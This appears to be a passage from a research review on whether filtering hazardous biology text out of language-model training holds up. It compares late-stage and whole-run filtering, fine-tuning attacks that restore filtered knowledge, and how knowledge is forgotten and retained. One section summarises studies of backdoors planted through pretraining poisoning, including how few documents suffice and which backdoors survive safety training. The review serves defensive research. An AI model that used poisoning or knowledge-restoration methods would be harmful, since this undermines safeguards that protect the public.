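Related text that the developer deliberately keeps has a similar effect, which the protein study measured. Removing proteins that resemble viral ones, as well as the viral ones themselves, increased the loss in predicting viral proteins by about half at 3 billion weights. Fine-tuning the filtered 3-billion-weight model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins alone also raised its score for viral mutations enough to close 63 per cent of the original gap. The unfiltered model improved with the same training too, so the filtered one remained behind. O'Brien and colleagues found that fine-tuning on encyclopaedia text did not restore the excluded knowledge in their filtered models, but the protein result suggests that a customer who fine-tunes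 a filtered model on a neighbouring subject may restore some of what the developer excluded. Related text does not explain why medicine returned so much faster than dual-use biology, though, since the biology models had also been trained on plenty of ordinary science, including billions of tokens of research papers.

A better candidate explanation is the test that decides when knowledge counts as restored. Glarou and Jaggi average the prediction error over every token of the medical papers, many of which are ordinary words and set phrases. A model can therefore cut its average error quickly by learning how such papers are written, long before it learns which drug treats which disease. Some of their suppressed models caught up at predicting medical text but still lagged on medical questions, which supports this explanation. O'Brien and colleagues score only the answers to questions, so knowing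 how medical papers are written helps less.

Fine-tuning does not always restore prediction more easily than other abilities. In the largest protein model, sequence prediction took about three times as much fine-tuning to restore as mutation scores did. But protein sequences have no writing style for a model to pick up, so this result may have little bearing on text. O'Brien and colleagues have published their models, so researchers could repeat their attack while also tracking how well the models predict held-out papers. If the prediction gap closed within the first million tokens while the question scores stayed low, most of the disagreement between the two studies would disappear.

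Some knowledge is also harder to restore. The biology questions cover specialised findings, many of which probably appear in only a few documents, whereas general medical vocabulary appears everywhere. Recovery can also vary within a single model. In the protein model with 650 million weights, about four fifths of the damage from filtering was on viruses that infect humans but are not on biosecurity control lists. Performance on that group was back to normal by the first test, after further training equal to at most 0.04 per cent of the pretraining tokens. Viruses that infect bacteria, together with unclassified ones, took about 0.3 per cent, at least seven times as much.

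The attackers also had unequal training material. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned on all 434,907 viral sequences that the narrower filter had removed. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on 24,453 documents, less than a thousandth of the number their keyword list had flagged. Those 24,453 documents were well chosen, and many of the flagged ones were harmless, but the unfiltered model had still seen far more on the subject than the attacker could supply. O'Brien and colleagues also averaged their result over four fine-tuning runs, whereas Glarou and Jaggi used the fastest settings for each model. O'Brien and colleagues accept that a different attack would probably do better.

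Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so any ranking is a judgement. The choice of test and the rarity of the knowledge seem to matter most, followed by leaks and the length of pretraining. A developer cannot apply a durability figure from one subject to another, because durability varies too widely even within one protein model.

### Whether 300 million tokens is enough

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not a large amount of fine-tuning in absolute terms, and that anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more at little extra cost. But they argue that suitable text is scarce. Based on the cost of making their harmless proxy material, they estimate that a good dataset might take tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert help. Text that teaches dangerous methods could be harder to assemble. As a precaution, the team did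 not release the documents its filter removed.

This answer depends on the estimate of how much text an attacker needs. O'Brien and colleagues' attack used about 150 million distinct tokens, which is more than a thousand books. If restoring hazardous knowledge takes that much text, collecting it is a serious job. Restoring medical prediction took only 0.1 million tokens, or about 75,000 words, the length of one novel. If hazardous knowledge takes that little, a shortage of data offers no protection.

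For proteins there is almost no barrier, because most of the relevant sequences are already public, as Maiwald and colleagues note. They conclude that filtering needs support from controls on access to the models or the data. Their results give some reason to think data controls could work. When they excluded only some viral families, the models generally got worse at those families and stayed about as good at the rest, so a model trained without a family's sequences does not easily infer them from related families.

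The data barrier probably hinders novices most, because they would struggle to tell useful papers from useless ones. Experts could choose papers better but would need the model less. None of these experiments shows how people with some training and a small budget would fare.

### Information in the prompt

Filtering limits what a model remembers from training, but a user can supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. When the abstract was in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking did better on this test because it interferes with the model's handling of the subject wherever the information comes from, and the team recommends using it together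 with filtering. Even the combination failed against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

The team replies that anyone who can find the right passage can also read it, so the model adds little. That holds for a test in which the answer sits in a single abstract, but it is less convincing for a strong model that can search the web, read dozens of papers, reconcile them and explain the result to a beginner. Neither the 6.9-billion-weight models nor this test could show how much such a model would help. Rathi and Radford also raise this concern about scale. They suggest that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from a few examples that a search tool brings back, or from the little hazardous data that gets past the filter. If so, filtering would become less effective beyond some model size, even though it became more effective as size increased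 across the range they tested.

They also see a partial compensation, because a model that lacks the knowledge has to work through the subject at length in its written reasoning, which gives monitoring software much more to catch. This helps a company that runs the model on its own computers, but not one that has released the weights.

A filtered model can still use dangerous information in documents supplied to it, which can be useful to a company that keeps its model's weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could serve one filtered model to everyone and connect it to a database of dual-use biology only for vetted users, such as vaccine researchers. Open-weight models don't allow this control, because anyone who downloads one can attach whatever documents they like.

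## Excluding hazardous data only from the last stages

Filtering a whole training run has to start before the first training step. A developer who decides later, or who adapts a base model that another company trained, can still filter the remaining training data. Late-stage filtering takes few resources, but no published study appears to have tested its durability by filtering the annealing data after unfiltered pretraining and then attacking the model. The arguments for and against it are based on arithmetic and small experiments with other kinds of text.

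### What a developer saves

In the training run that O'Brien and colleagues described, the annealing corpus had 89 million documents, against 410 million for pretraining, and running the classifier on it took about a ninth as much computation. Filtering both corpora took 0.83 per cent as much computation as training the model, while filtering only the annealing corpus took 0.61 per cent. The difference is small because about 70 per cent of the computation for filtering both corpora went on generating examples with a large language model and training the classifier, which takes the same amount of computation however much text is filtered.

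Computing time is a somewhat better reason to filter only the last stages. The team's filtering run took about 2,900 GPU hours (80 GPUs for about a day and a half), compared with 15,600 to train one model. That added time would matter to a group with few GPUs.

Filtering only the last stages mainly saves the developer from repeating the earlier pretraining. A model already trained on 500 billion tokens needs only another 50 billion to finish, which is one eleventh of the run and takes about 1,400 GPU hours. If the filter missed a topic, the developer can return to the 500-billion-token checkpoint and anneal again. This saving gives developers of leading models a strong reason to want late-stage filtering to work.

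A company that downloads a finished base model and continues pretraining it on its own corpus can filter only that corpus. Filtering it stops the company from adding hazardous knowledge to the model. Whether clean text can also displace hazardous knowledge the model already has is a separate question.

### How much flagged text stays in the run

If O'Brien and colleagues had filtered only the annealing data, between two thirds and four fifths of the documents their filters flagged would have stayed in the training run. The share is higher when estimated in tokens. The keyword list alone removed 8.42 per cent of pretraining documents and 9.36 per cent of annealing documents. The narrowest filter, which added the classifier at its most permissive setting, removed 0.94 per cent and 2.02 per cent. The token estimates below apply these percentages to 500 billion pretraining tokens and 50 billion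 annealing tokens.

| Filter | Flagged tokens in pretraining | Flagged tokens in annealing | Share left by filtering annealing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list alone | 42.1 billion | 4.7 billion | 90% |
| Keyword list plus permissive classifier | 4.7 billion | 1.0 billion | 82% |

The calculation approximates a share of tokens by a share of documents. Annealing documents average about 560 tokens and pretraining documents about 1,220, so counting documents instead of tokens gives lower figures. The lengths of the flagged documents are unpublished, but these documents are probably longer than average in both stages because a long document is more likely to contain two listed terms.

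Even if the keyword list had flagged every research paper and encyclopaedia article in the annealing mix, along with the usual share of its web pages, filtering only the annealing data would still have left about 70 per cent of the flagged text in the run. The annealing data would have held about 17 billion flagged tokens in that case.

Other developers' last stages are no larger as a share of training. In *Apertus* (2025), a multilingual model, the final stage covers the last 1.5 trillion of 15 trillion tokens, also a tenth. Mid-training in Olmo 3 was under 2 per cent of the total, so filtering only that stage would leave about 98 per cent of the hazardous text if that text were spread evenly, and somewhat less if it were concentrated in the mid-training data.

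### Whether late text counts for more

These figures would matter less if a model learned much more from a late token than from an early one. With the keyword list, late-stage filtering would remove half of the effective exposure only if the model learned nine times as much from a flagged token in annealing as from one in pretraining. With the narrowest filter, it would have to learn nearly five times as much.

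Some evidence suggests that text seen late in training affects a model more than earlier text does. Tu and colleagues report that mid-training improves models faster than pretraining does, with less data and computation. They also cite evidence that when about 1 per cent of the training examples are instructions, a model needs considerably less instruction training afterwards. Developers therefore choose the late-stage data mix carefully. OLMo 2's developers tested candidate mixes in short annealing runs before choosing one. O'Brien and colleagues' annealing data was unusually rich in science, so a late filter might have removed more knowledge from their model than from a typical one. But annealing data is also cleaner than ordinary web text and closer in format to the tests, and these results don't separate the effect of timing from that of quality.

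In an experiment reported in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, researchers trained models with 160 million weights on a long stream of web text. They inserted a fixed block of training on another task into the stream and varied only its position. They then fine-tuned each model on that task and counted the steps it took to recover. When the task was sorting news stories by topic, recovery tended to take fewer steps the later the block had come, and the number dropped sharply when the block was near the end of the stream. A text-generation task showed a weaker version of the same trend.

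Late exposure thus helped the attacker more than the same amount of early exposure. However, the comparison did not include a model that never saw the block, so it does not show how much the early exposure helped. The tasks also involved skills rather than factual knowledge, and in the news experiment the attacker retrained only the model's final layer.

The researchers also give a calculation that can be done by hand. A model has a single weight, which starts at zero, and each training step moves it a fixed fraction of the way towards the current example's target. One harmful example has a target of either +1 or −1, and every safe example has a target of 0. Suppose the fraction is one tenth and the harmful example's target is +1. If that example comes last, the weight ends at 0.1. If 50 safe examples follow it, the weight shrinks to about 0.0005. An attacker then trains on the harmful example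 until the error, half the squared distance from the target, falls to 0.1. This takes seven steps in the first case and eight in the second. A model that never saw the harmful example also needs eight.

In this toy model, filtering only the late stages is as durable as filtering the whole run, although the weight's sign never changes, so anyone who inspected it could still tell what the early example had taught. Late filtering works here because every safe example pushes directly against the harmful one. But a language model has billions of weights, and a page about cooking or contract law probably does little to the ones that encode facts about viruses, so much of the clean text in a filtered annealing mix may leave those facts intact.

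Annealing is also a poor way to make a model forget, because developers design it to preserve earlier abilities, as Tu and colleagues note. A developer who filters hazardous data from the mix but otherwise anneals normally will probably preserve the hazardous knowledge too.

Rathi and Radford report that filtering brings most of its benefit early in training. If that also holds for resistance to fine-tuning, a filter that starts in the last tenth of the run would miss most of the benefit. Feng and colleagues find that early training makes a skill harder to forget, which suggests the same conclusion.

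The amount of hazardous data a model sees early in training is a further problem. Even the narrowest filter flagged about 15 times as many tokens in the pretraining data as O'Brien and colleagues used in their whole fine-tuning attack. Some of the flagged pages were harmless, and the rest were scattered among hundreds of billions of other tokens, so the model would have learned less per token from them than from papers chosen by an attacker. Still, a model that has read that much about a subject has had ample opportunity to learn it.

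### The grid of filters

O'Brien and colleagues trained a model with each combination of two filters in pretraining and annealing. One filter was the keyword list alone, and the other was the list followed by the classifier at its cautious setting. Each cell in the table shows the score on the multiple-choice biology questions, then the score with the answer options hidden. Chance is 25 per cent on both.

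| Pretraining filter | No annealing filter | List plus classifier in annealing | List alone in annealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% / 36.3% | Not trained | Not trained |
| List plus classifier | Not trained | 35.3% / 25.7% | 36.8% / 25.2% |
| List alone | Not trained | 34.0% / 26.8% | 35.4% / 24.4% |

The four filtered models score about the same, between 29.9 and 31.0 per cent averaged over the two tests, while the unfiltered model scores 39.7. Switching the annealing filter from the classifier version to the stricter list raised the multiple-choice score by about 1.5 points and lowered the score on the other test by between 0.5 and 2.3 points. With 868 questions in one test and 1,076 in the other, chance alone produces differences of that size.

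The stricter annealing filter may weaken a model's general abilities. It lowered the average on four general tests from 57.9 to 55.5 per cent in one pair of models and from 57.4 to 56.2 per cent in the other, though most of the drop came from the last-word test, which is noisy. A developer who filters annealing data still has reason to use a precise filter, because annealing is partly meant to teach the science that a crude filter removes.

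Every filtered model in the grid was filtered in both stages. The two cells in the top row for models filtered only in the late stage are empty, so the grid cannot show how the timing of filtering matters. The scores were also measured before any fine-tuning attack, so even if those cells were filled, they would show only what the models knew on release, not how easily an attacker could restore the missing knowledge.

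### An experiment that the released models make possible

Filling the top row would not require another pretraining run. O'Brien and colleagues published four models saved after 500 billion tokens, just before annealing: one unfiltered, one filtered with the keyword list, and two filtered with the list plus the classifier at its cautious and permissive settings. An experimenter could anneal the unfiltered one on a filtered mix and run the same attack on it as on the finished models. Comparing it with the model that was never filtered would show how much late-stage filtering helps, and comparing it with the fully filtered model would show how much less it helps than filtering throughout.

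The annealing would take about 1,400 GPU hours, which would cost less than 6,000 dollars at the price of roughly four dollars an hour that Maiwald and colleagues used. When the team released its models in 2025, it invited other researchers to stress-test them, but no published work seems to have used the pre-annealing versions this way. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* reports attacks only on two of the team's finished models.

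The closest studies vary the timing of interventions other than data exclusion. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) includes a model that trains normally until mid-training, then receives added commentary on selected documents. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) varies when safety training starts in a 600-billion-token run. Both concern how a model behaves, not what it knows. Glarou and Jaggi found that medical knowledge was harder to restore when their reversed training steps started later in the run. This doesn't show that excluding data only in the last stages works, because none of those models had trained on unfiltered early data.

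A model with unfiltered pretraining and filtered annealing would probably recover hazardous knowledge much faster than a fully filtered one. It might recover somewhat more slowly than a model that saw hazardous text to the end. No one has run this experiment, so both predictions are inferences from the amount of early exposure and from results on other tasks, and the size of either gap is unknown.

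### Filtered pretraining with an unfiltered finish

A developer can accidentally filter the pretraining data but not the annealing data, because annealing data has already passed a quality check and looks safe. In O'Brien and colleagues' corpus, the keyword list flagged similar shares of pretraining and annealing documents. After the permissive classifier cleared the harmless matches, annealing documents were about twice as likely as pretraining documents to remain flagged.

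If the team had left the annealing data unfiltered, the model would have trained on about 1 billion tokens that the narrowest filter flags. That is more than three times as many tokens as the team used in its fine-tuning attack, and nearly seven times as much distinct text, because the attack trained the model on every document twice. The comparison overstates the danger in one respect, because an attacker trains only on the chosen subject, while annealing spreads it through 50 billion tokens of other material. But no further pretraining follows annealing to weaken what the model has just learned, and the experiment with the 160-million-weight model suggests that the most recent material is the easiest to recover.

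Rathi and Radford suggest that a company could offer a filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users, making the capable model by training the filtered one on the excluded material. They expect this to be reasonably efficient for a developer, though still expensive for an attacker. An unfiltered annealing stage is also training at a developer's scale, so it could bring back a good deal of the knowledge that filtered pretraining had kept out. The same could happen when another company downloads a filtered model and continues pretraining it on biomedical papers, and the original developer cannot prevent this.

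Whether this combination is safer than late-stage filtering again depends on how much more a model learns from a late flagged token than from an early one. Unfiltered annealing lets in between a tenth and a fifth of the flagged tokens, and late-stage filtering lets in the rest. If the model learns between five and nine times as much from a late token, the two are roughly equally safe, and above that range late-stage filtering would be safer. A developer who has already filtered the pretraining data has no reason to leave the annealing mix unfiltered, because running the finished classifier over it took O'Brien and colleagues only about 0.025 per cent of the computation used for training.

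## What early exposure leaves behind

If a developer filters only the last stages of training, the model trains on hazardous text for a long period and then without it for a short one. The filter's value depends on how much the early text still affects the model when training ends.

Text seen early in training can leave three kinds of trace. The model may still answer questions about the subject, which a test before release will find. It may fail the questions but relearn the material faster than a control model that never saw it, a difference that shows up only when someone fine-tunes both models. Or it may have kept only groundwork, such as the vocabulary of virology and the way scientists write about it, which makes anything in the field easier to learn.

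The speech models that Plantinga and colleagues trained on German and then on French show that one of these traces can persist without another. After about 4,000 updates on French, the models predicted German barely better than they did with shuffled audio input (25.9 against 25.4 per cent), so almost none of their ability to predict German remained. Yet they showed relearning savings of about 14 per cent. Little of that came from general speech learning, since starting on English helped far less.

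The trace was in the lowest four of the network's twelve layers, which process raw sound. When the researchers replaced those layers with ones from a model that had not been trained on German speech, the advantage shrank considerably. They argue that later learning builds on these low-level features, so training rarely changes them, while it readily overwrites higher-level ones. If text models work the same way, the basic features that later learning builds on should last longer than individual facts.

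### Early mixing and later forgetting

Feng and colleagues published the closest experiments on text in May 2026, although they studied knowledge that a developer would want to keep. They pretrained each model on web text, using about 10 billion tokens for models with 135 million weights and 20 billion for models with 1 billion. They then specialised it on a target corpus of up to 300 million tokens, either music or instruction-following examples, and finally fine-tuned it for 200 million tokens on something else, such as chemistry. The researchers varied how much of the target corpus they mixed into pretraining, from none to one full pass. They measured loss on held-out text because models this small score close to chance on most tasks.

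Mixing music text into pretraining barely changed how well the models predicted music at the end of the specialisation stage, so its benefit appeared only after the chemistry stage. Mixing still reduced forgetting when every model was trained on the same amount of music text. The researchers conclude that, in that case, it is best to put some of the text in pretraining and some in a dedicated stage.

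To check that these results did not depend on one lucky choice of training settings, the team repeated the comparison across many learning rates and batch sizes, and compared the best trade-offs each approach could reach. In models with 135 million weights, mixing helped in all four combinations of target and later subject. In models with 1 billion, it helped when the target was music or a modern mixture of chat, mathematics, code and safety examples. It did not noticeably help the models keep an older set of instruction examples while they learned a new subject, though it did help them keep their general ability.

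The team also looked for the effect in OLMo 2, a published model with 7 billion weights. They could not change its pretraining data, so they measured how familiar each of 50,000 instruction examples was by the model's loss on it before any instruction training. They then fine-tuned the instruction-trained version on chemistry. Among examples that this version had predicted equally well before that, it forgot the familiar ones about a quarter as much as the unfamiliar ones. This is only a correlation, and familiar examples may also be simpler or more common.

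### The theory, step by step

Feng and colleagues explain the effect with a network of two matrices multiplied together, which is simple enough to solve mathematically. The network trains on three tasks in turn. Each task is a set of features, each with its own strength. Common features, which stand for things like grammar, have the same strength in every task. Contested features matter in every task, but their strength differs between tasks. Private features matter only for the target subject, and no other text activates them.

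1. *Pretraining.* A network of this kind learns features one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Ordinary web text never activates a private feature, so pretraining never reaches it. If a fraction α of the text is about the target subject, and the feature has strength β there, its strength in the mixture is αβ. With 2 per cent target text and a strength of 5, that comes to 0.1. If this is more than the strength of the contested features, the network learns the private feature first.

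2. *Specialisation.* The size of each update to a feature is proportional to the feature's current strength, so a feature at zero stays at zero. A network that never met the target subject in pretraining can fit it only by changing contested features. A network with early exposure can use its private features instead.

3. *Later fine-tuning.* The new subject does not activate the private features, so training leaves them exactly as they were. It does activate the contested features, and pulls them towards the values it needs. The network without early exposure therefore loses what it learned about the target, and the network with early exposure loses nothing.

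The assumptions behind this argument, as stated in the paper's appendix, cannot all be true. One is that a private feature is less than half as strong as the gap between a contested feature's strengths in target text and in general text. This rules out another assumption, that the private feature outweighs the contested ones in the mixture. The first assumption seems to matter only for the final inequality, which holds without it if training has nearly converged, so the argument can probably be repaired.

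Taken literally, the theory implies that late-stage filtering would work poorly, because unfiltered pretraining would create features specific to the hazardous subject and a filtered annealing mix would never change them. It also implies that a never-exposed model could never acquire those features by fine-tuning. That is too strong, because the filtered protein models that Maiwald and colleagues attacked caught up completely. Real networks start from small weights rather than zeros, and ordinary biology text surely activates many of the same features as hazardous biology. The theory suggests the direction of the effect but not its size.

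### Whether this carries over to hazardous data

The training of one of Feng and colleagues' models resembles late-stage filtering. The model read all its music during pretraining, skipped the specialisation stage, and then trained only on chemistry. It kept more of what it learned from the music than a model that had read the same music last. The amount of text is also realistic, since a full pass over the music corpus made up between 0.3 and 3 per cent of pretraining, depending on the corpus size, and O'Brien and colleagues' narrowest filter flagged 0.9 per cent of pretraining documents.

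However, the music was mixed in throughout pretraining, and the chemistry stage was only 1 or 2 per cent as long as pretraining. A filtered annealing stage like O'Brien and colleagues' would be a tenth as long as pretraining, giving the model more time to forget. A model that has kept more knowledge should also have less to relearn, which is what matters to an attacker, but Feng and colleagues did not test this.

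An attacker with little data is in the same position as a company fine-tuning a model on a small private corpus. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, Baek, Monti and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 1 billion weights on 200 billion tokens, mixed a corpus of about 300 million specialised tokens into some of the runs, and then fine-tuned every model on that corpus. Early exposure lowered the final loss by 0.8 per cent for chemistry, 1.5 per cent for mathematical proofs and 2 per cent for music. These differences are small, but a model without early exposure needed 1.4 to 1.75 times as many pretraining tokens to reach the same loss.

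Most of the benefit came from less overfitting. When a model is fine-tuned on a small corpus, it soon starts memorising the text instead of learning the subject, and loss on unseen text starts to rise after about five passes. A model with early exposure starts closer to the target performance, so fine-tuning can stop sooner. This is worrying for a developer who hopes that a shortage of good text will hold attackers back, because early exposure lets attackers get more out of the little text they have. But these models saw the specialised text until pretraining ended, so the experiment cannot show how much of the benefit a final stage without that text would have removed.

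### Knowledge that a test no longer finds

In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a model on invented biographies until it recalled every fact, then fine-tuned it on biographies of new people. With one set of new biographies, recall of some old facts collapsed, partly recovered while the model was training only on the new ones, and then slowly declined.

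They traced the collapse to a shift shared by all the stored facts. If the answers to the new facts all come from one part of the vocabulary, every update pushes the model's internal representations of old and new facts in the same direction. The model then favours that part of the vocabulary over old answers from elsewhere, even though the old facts keep their positions relative to one another. The network also has a normalisation step that fixes the overall size of each representation, so a large common shift shrinks the part specific to each fact. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shift interferes with them, so training reverses it and the old facts reappear. Meanwhile, smaller changes to the representations of individual facts build up and do lasting damage.

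In a pretrained language model, removing a single direction from each weight update was enough to bring old facts back. A model that scores low straight after clean training can therefore still hold hazardous knowledge that returns without any hazardous text. This is less likely after a broad annealing mix. When the new answers came from the whole vocabulary, the model lost old facts slowly and steadily, with no collapse or recovery. That kind of loss would erase hazardous facts rather than hide them, but a short final stage might not erase many.

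A model can also keep assigning a raised probability to a fact after it can no longer answer questions about it. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught a model of 4 billion weights twenty invented facts, one after another. When they taught each fact by repeating the same statement, the model ended up answering only 1 per cent of the questions about earlier facts correctly. In 54 cases it failed every question about a fact but still gave the sentence stating it a raised probability, typically keeping 69 per cent of the original increase. The researchers did not measure whether the model would relearn those facts faster, and they added all the facts after pretraining.

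In a second experiment, O'Neill and colleagues found that how well a fact survived depended on how they taught the later facts. Accuracy on the earlier fact was 8 or 9 per cent after they taught ten later facts by repetition, and 44 to 48 per cent after they taught ten with varied examples. How they had taught the earlier fact made no clear difference. This seems to conflict with Feng and colleagues' claim that the way a model acquires knowledge determines how long it lasts, but O'Neill and colleagues compared two styles of fine-tuning and did not test pretraining. An annealing mix is also varied text, so it may erase less than a developer hopes.

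### How facts come and go during a training run

*Understanding Memorisation in LLMs* (2024) reports that when models memorised one batch of random strings after another, each new batch displaced earlier ones, but forgetting slowed as the models memorised more. Later work has followed forgetting through whole pretraining runs.

*Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) reports ten experiments run while training a single model of 1.5 billion weights on 210 billion tokens. In one, the researchers leaked the answers to test questions into the training data. Leaking them four times raised the model's scores by about one percentage point, and leaking them 144 times raised the scores by 19 points. In another, the model's predictions for a batch of text improved sharply as soon as it had trained on that batch, but much of the improvement then faded. In a third, the researchers marked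 some of the text with random noise, and the marks were easier to detect the later they appeared in training.

*LMEnt* (2025), a set of models whose training data researchers can search for particular facts, shows a similar pattern. The models learned and forgot facts throughout pretraining, and the share of newly learned facts was highest in the last 20,000 steps. All this favours late-stage filtering, since it suggests that much of the effect of early training text fades and that the latest text has the most influence.

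Rare passages can be an exception. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied passages that Pythia, a family of published models, could recite word for word at the end of training. In the model with 1 billion weights, these passages began to stand out from similar ones within the first 1,000 steps, less than 1 per cent of the run. By step 10,000, the model predicted more than 80 per cent of their tokens correctly.

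The researchers then estimated how training on other text affected the model's ability to recite these passages. For passages with more than five copies in the corpus, other text made the model less likely to recite them, so it needed the repeats to retain them. For passages with five copies or fewer, other text had almost no effect on average, so the model mostly kept the ones it had stored. If the same is true of hazardous facts that appear in only a few papers, training on clean text would do little to remove the ones the model had learned.

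But Eichin and colleagues chose passages that the finished model could still recite, so their sample leaves out rare passages that the model learned and then lost. There may be far more of those. They also tested only exact recitation, with 32 passages of each type. Their result shows that some rare text lasts, but not what proportion does.

### Backdoors planted in pretraining

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when a particular trigger appears in its input. Researchers plant backdoors in pretraining to test whether the developer's later training removes them, so their results directly measure how long something learned in pretraining can last.

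In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models with 600 million to 7 billion weights on data that included documents teaching four unwanted behaviours. These documents made up 0.1 per cent of the data. Three of the behaviours outlasted ordinary instruction and safety training, and the simplest, producing gibberish when a trigger appeared, did so even when the documents made up only 0.001 per cent. The fourth, switching off refusals when a trigger appeared, did not survive, and it was the one that safety training most directly opposes. This fits the one-weight calculation in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, where the later examples also directly opposed the earlier one.

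Later work supports these results. Bordt and Pawelczyk reproduced two of the backdoors in their own run. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that a backdoor introduced during pretraining survived clean post-training, including reinforcement learning. The backdoor persisted more strongly as models grew from 0.6 to 4 billion weights.

Post-training differs from a long stretch of clean pretraining, though, and the planted documents in these experiments were spread over the whole corpus, so the models were still training on some of them near the end. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing clean late-stage pretraining in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They planted a backdoor in a 6.9-billion-parameter model halfway through its pretraining, then continued pretraining on clean text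 for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had planted it, but they tried only three ways of planting it and drew no general rule. Since 1,700 steps is a little over 1 per cent of that model's full run, a clean final tenth might weaken a backdoor much further.

### Whether models become harder to teach

A model that missed a subject during pretraining might also learn it poorly later. Researchers call a network's declining ability to learn new things loss of plasticity. If pretraining caused much of this loss, an attacker would take longer to teach the subject to a model that had never seen it, and filtering the data throughout pretraining would be more durable.

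*Retentive or Forgetful?* (2023) tested older models such as BERT and GPT-2 and found that longer pretraining helped them memorise new facts faster and better. But Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) reported in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that models adapt less well if pretraining goes on too long.

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for the point at which plasticity loss begins. They trained models of 5 million to 314 million weights on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After every cycle they taught a copy of the model a ninth language, Vietnamese, and measured how quickly it learned. Every model eventually learned more slowly. The two smallest began to decline right after the first cycle, and the one with 83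 million weights only after the seventh.

By then, the 83-million-weight model had trained on 280 billion tokens, more than 3,000 per weight, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' model trained on about 80 per weight. Loss of plasticity therefore probably didn't slow the attack on that model much. However, the number of tokens needed before the decline starts grows more slowly than model size, so the margin should shrink in larger models. The researchers found some loss of plasticity even when they mixed the languages together, as in ordinary pretraining.

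Before the decline, training on other languages made Vietnamese easier to learn, by more than 1.5 per cent in the largest model. Similarly, a filter that removes hazardous biology but keeps ordinary biology will leave the model with plenty of knowledge that makes it easier for an attacker to teach it the hazardous material, so late-stage and whole-run filtering probably differ little in this respect.

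Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, tested whether the first data a model sees limits what it can learn later. They trained language models of 100 million to 1 billion weights on English, code, mathematics, German or Finnish for the first half of training, then mainly on English for the second. At every size, the models that started on something other than English ended up worse at English. Those models had also seen about half as much English, so the gap reflects how much English they saw as well as when they saw it, although the researchers considered each half long enough for the models to stop improving.

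Replacing some updates throughout training with updates on samples of the later English text reduced the gap. This is useful when the developer wants the model to learn a subject. If the subject is hazardous, unfiltered early pretraining would accidentally do roughly the same thing, preparing the model to learn from text that the developer hopes it will never train on again.

Harwani and Zheng also trained small image classifiers, first on pictures with random labels and then mainly on correctly labelled ones. The early phase made small networks worse at predicting the correct labels, even though by then they performed poorly on the random ones. Early training can thus affect later learning even after the behaviour it taught has disappeared. The effect faded quickly in larger networks, which had spare capacity.

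The timing of groundwork may also matter. *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) describes adding abstract data, as distinct from natural language, before, during or after ordinary pretraining, and then fine-tuning the models to answer questions. The abstract data helped most when it came first, less when it came midway, and on average not at all when it came last. A filter applied late in training would come after the period when this kind of learning has the most effect.

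### How much early exposure would be safe

A safe dose would be an amount of early hazardous text that gives an attacker no advantage over starting from a control model that never saw any. To find it, an experimenter could pretrain several models with increasing numbers of hazardous documents early in the run, finish training each on the same clean text, and attack them all the same way. The safe dose would be the largest at which relearning savings stay within the variation between repeated runs. Repeating the experiment at several model sizes would show whether the limit is a number of documents or a share of the corpus. The experimenter would also need to vary the amount of clean text, since a dose that is safe after 50 billion clean tokens may not be safe after 5 billion.

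Souly and colleagues measured something like this for backdoors, though without a final stretch of training on clean data. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 planted documents but failed with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the backdoor's success depended on the number of planted documents, not their share of the corpus. If hazardous knowledge behaved the same way, filtering that starts late in training would become less effective as corpora grow, because the model would see more hazardous documents before filtering began.

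O'Brien and colleagues filtered data throughout the training run, and their results give some reason to doubt that so few documents could teach a whole subject. At their keyword list's 2 per cent miss rate, about 80,000 of the documents their narrowest filter was meant to catch would have entered pretraining, over 300 times as many as the backdoors needed. Yet the filtered models knew little of the subject and resisted a long attack, probably because every backdoor document teaches the same simple rule, whereas each virology paper teaches something different.

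An amount of exposure that is safe for a whole subject may be far too much for a single fact. One method described the same way in a few hundred documents may be closer to the case the backdoor researchers studied. Bordt and Pawelczyk's leaked test answers had a small effect after four repeats and a large one after 144, which also suggests that repetition of the same content matters most. Eichin and colleagues found that a model sometimes retains text that appeared only a handful of times in its training data.

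In the speech models, longer early training did not always leave a stronger trace. The trace of German and other first languages nearly doubled as Plantinga and colleagues lengthened early training from 3,400 to 5,000 updates. It peaked between 5,000 and 6,700 updates and had started to shrink by 8,400. If text models behave the same way, a developer could not infer the effect of a little early exposure by scaling down the effect of a lot.

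## What the timing of safety training shows about behaviour

Researchers have run better-controlled timing experiments on models' behaviour than on their knowledge. Behaviour means a model's tendencies, such as whether it refuses a harmful request, deceives a user or writes abuse. Knowledge means the facts and methods it can state correctly. A model may know how to grow a pathogen but refuse to explain it, or agree to explain it but give incorrect instructions.

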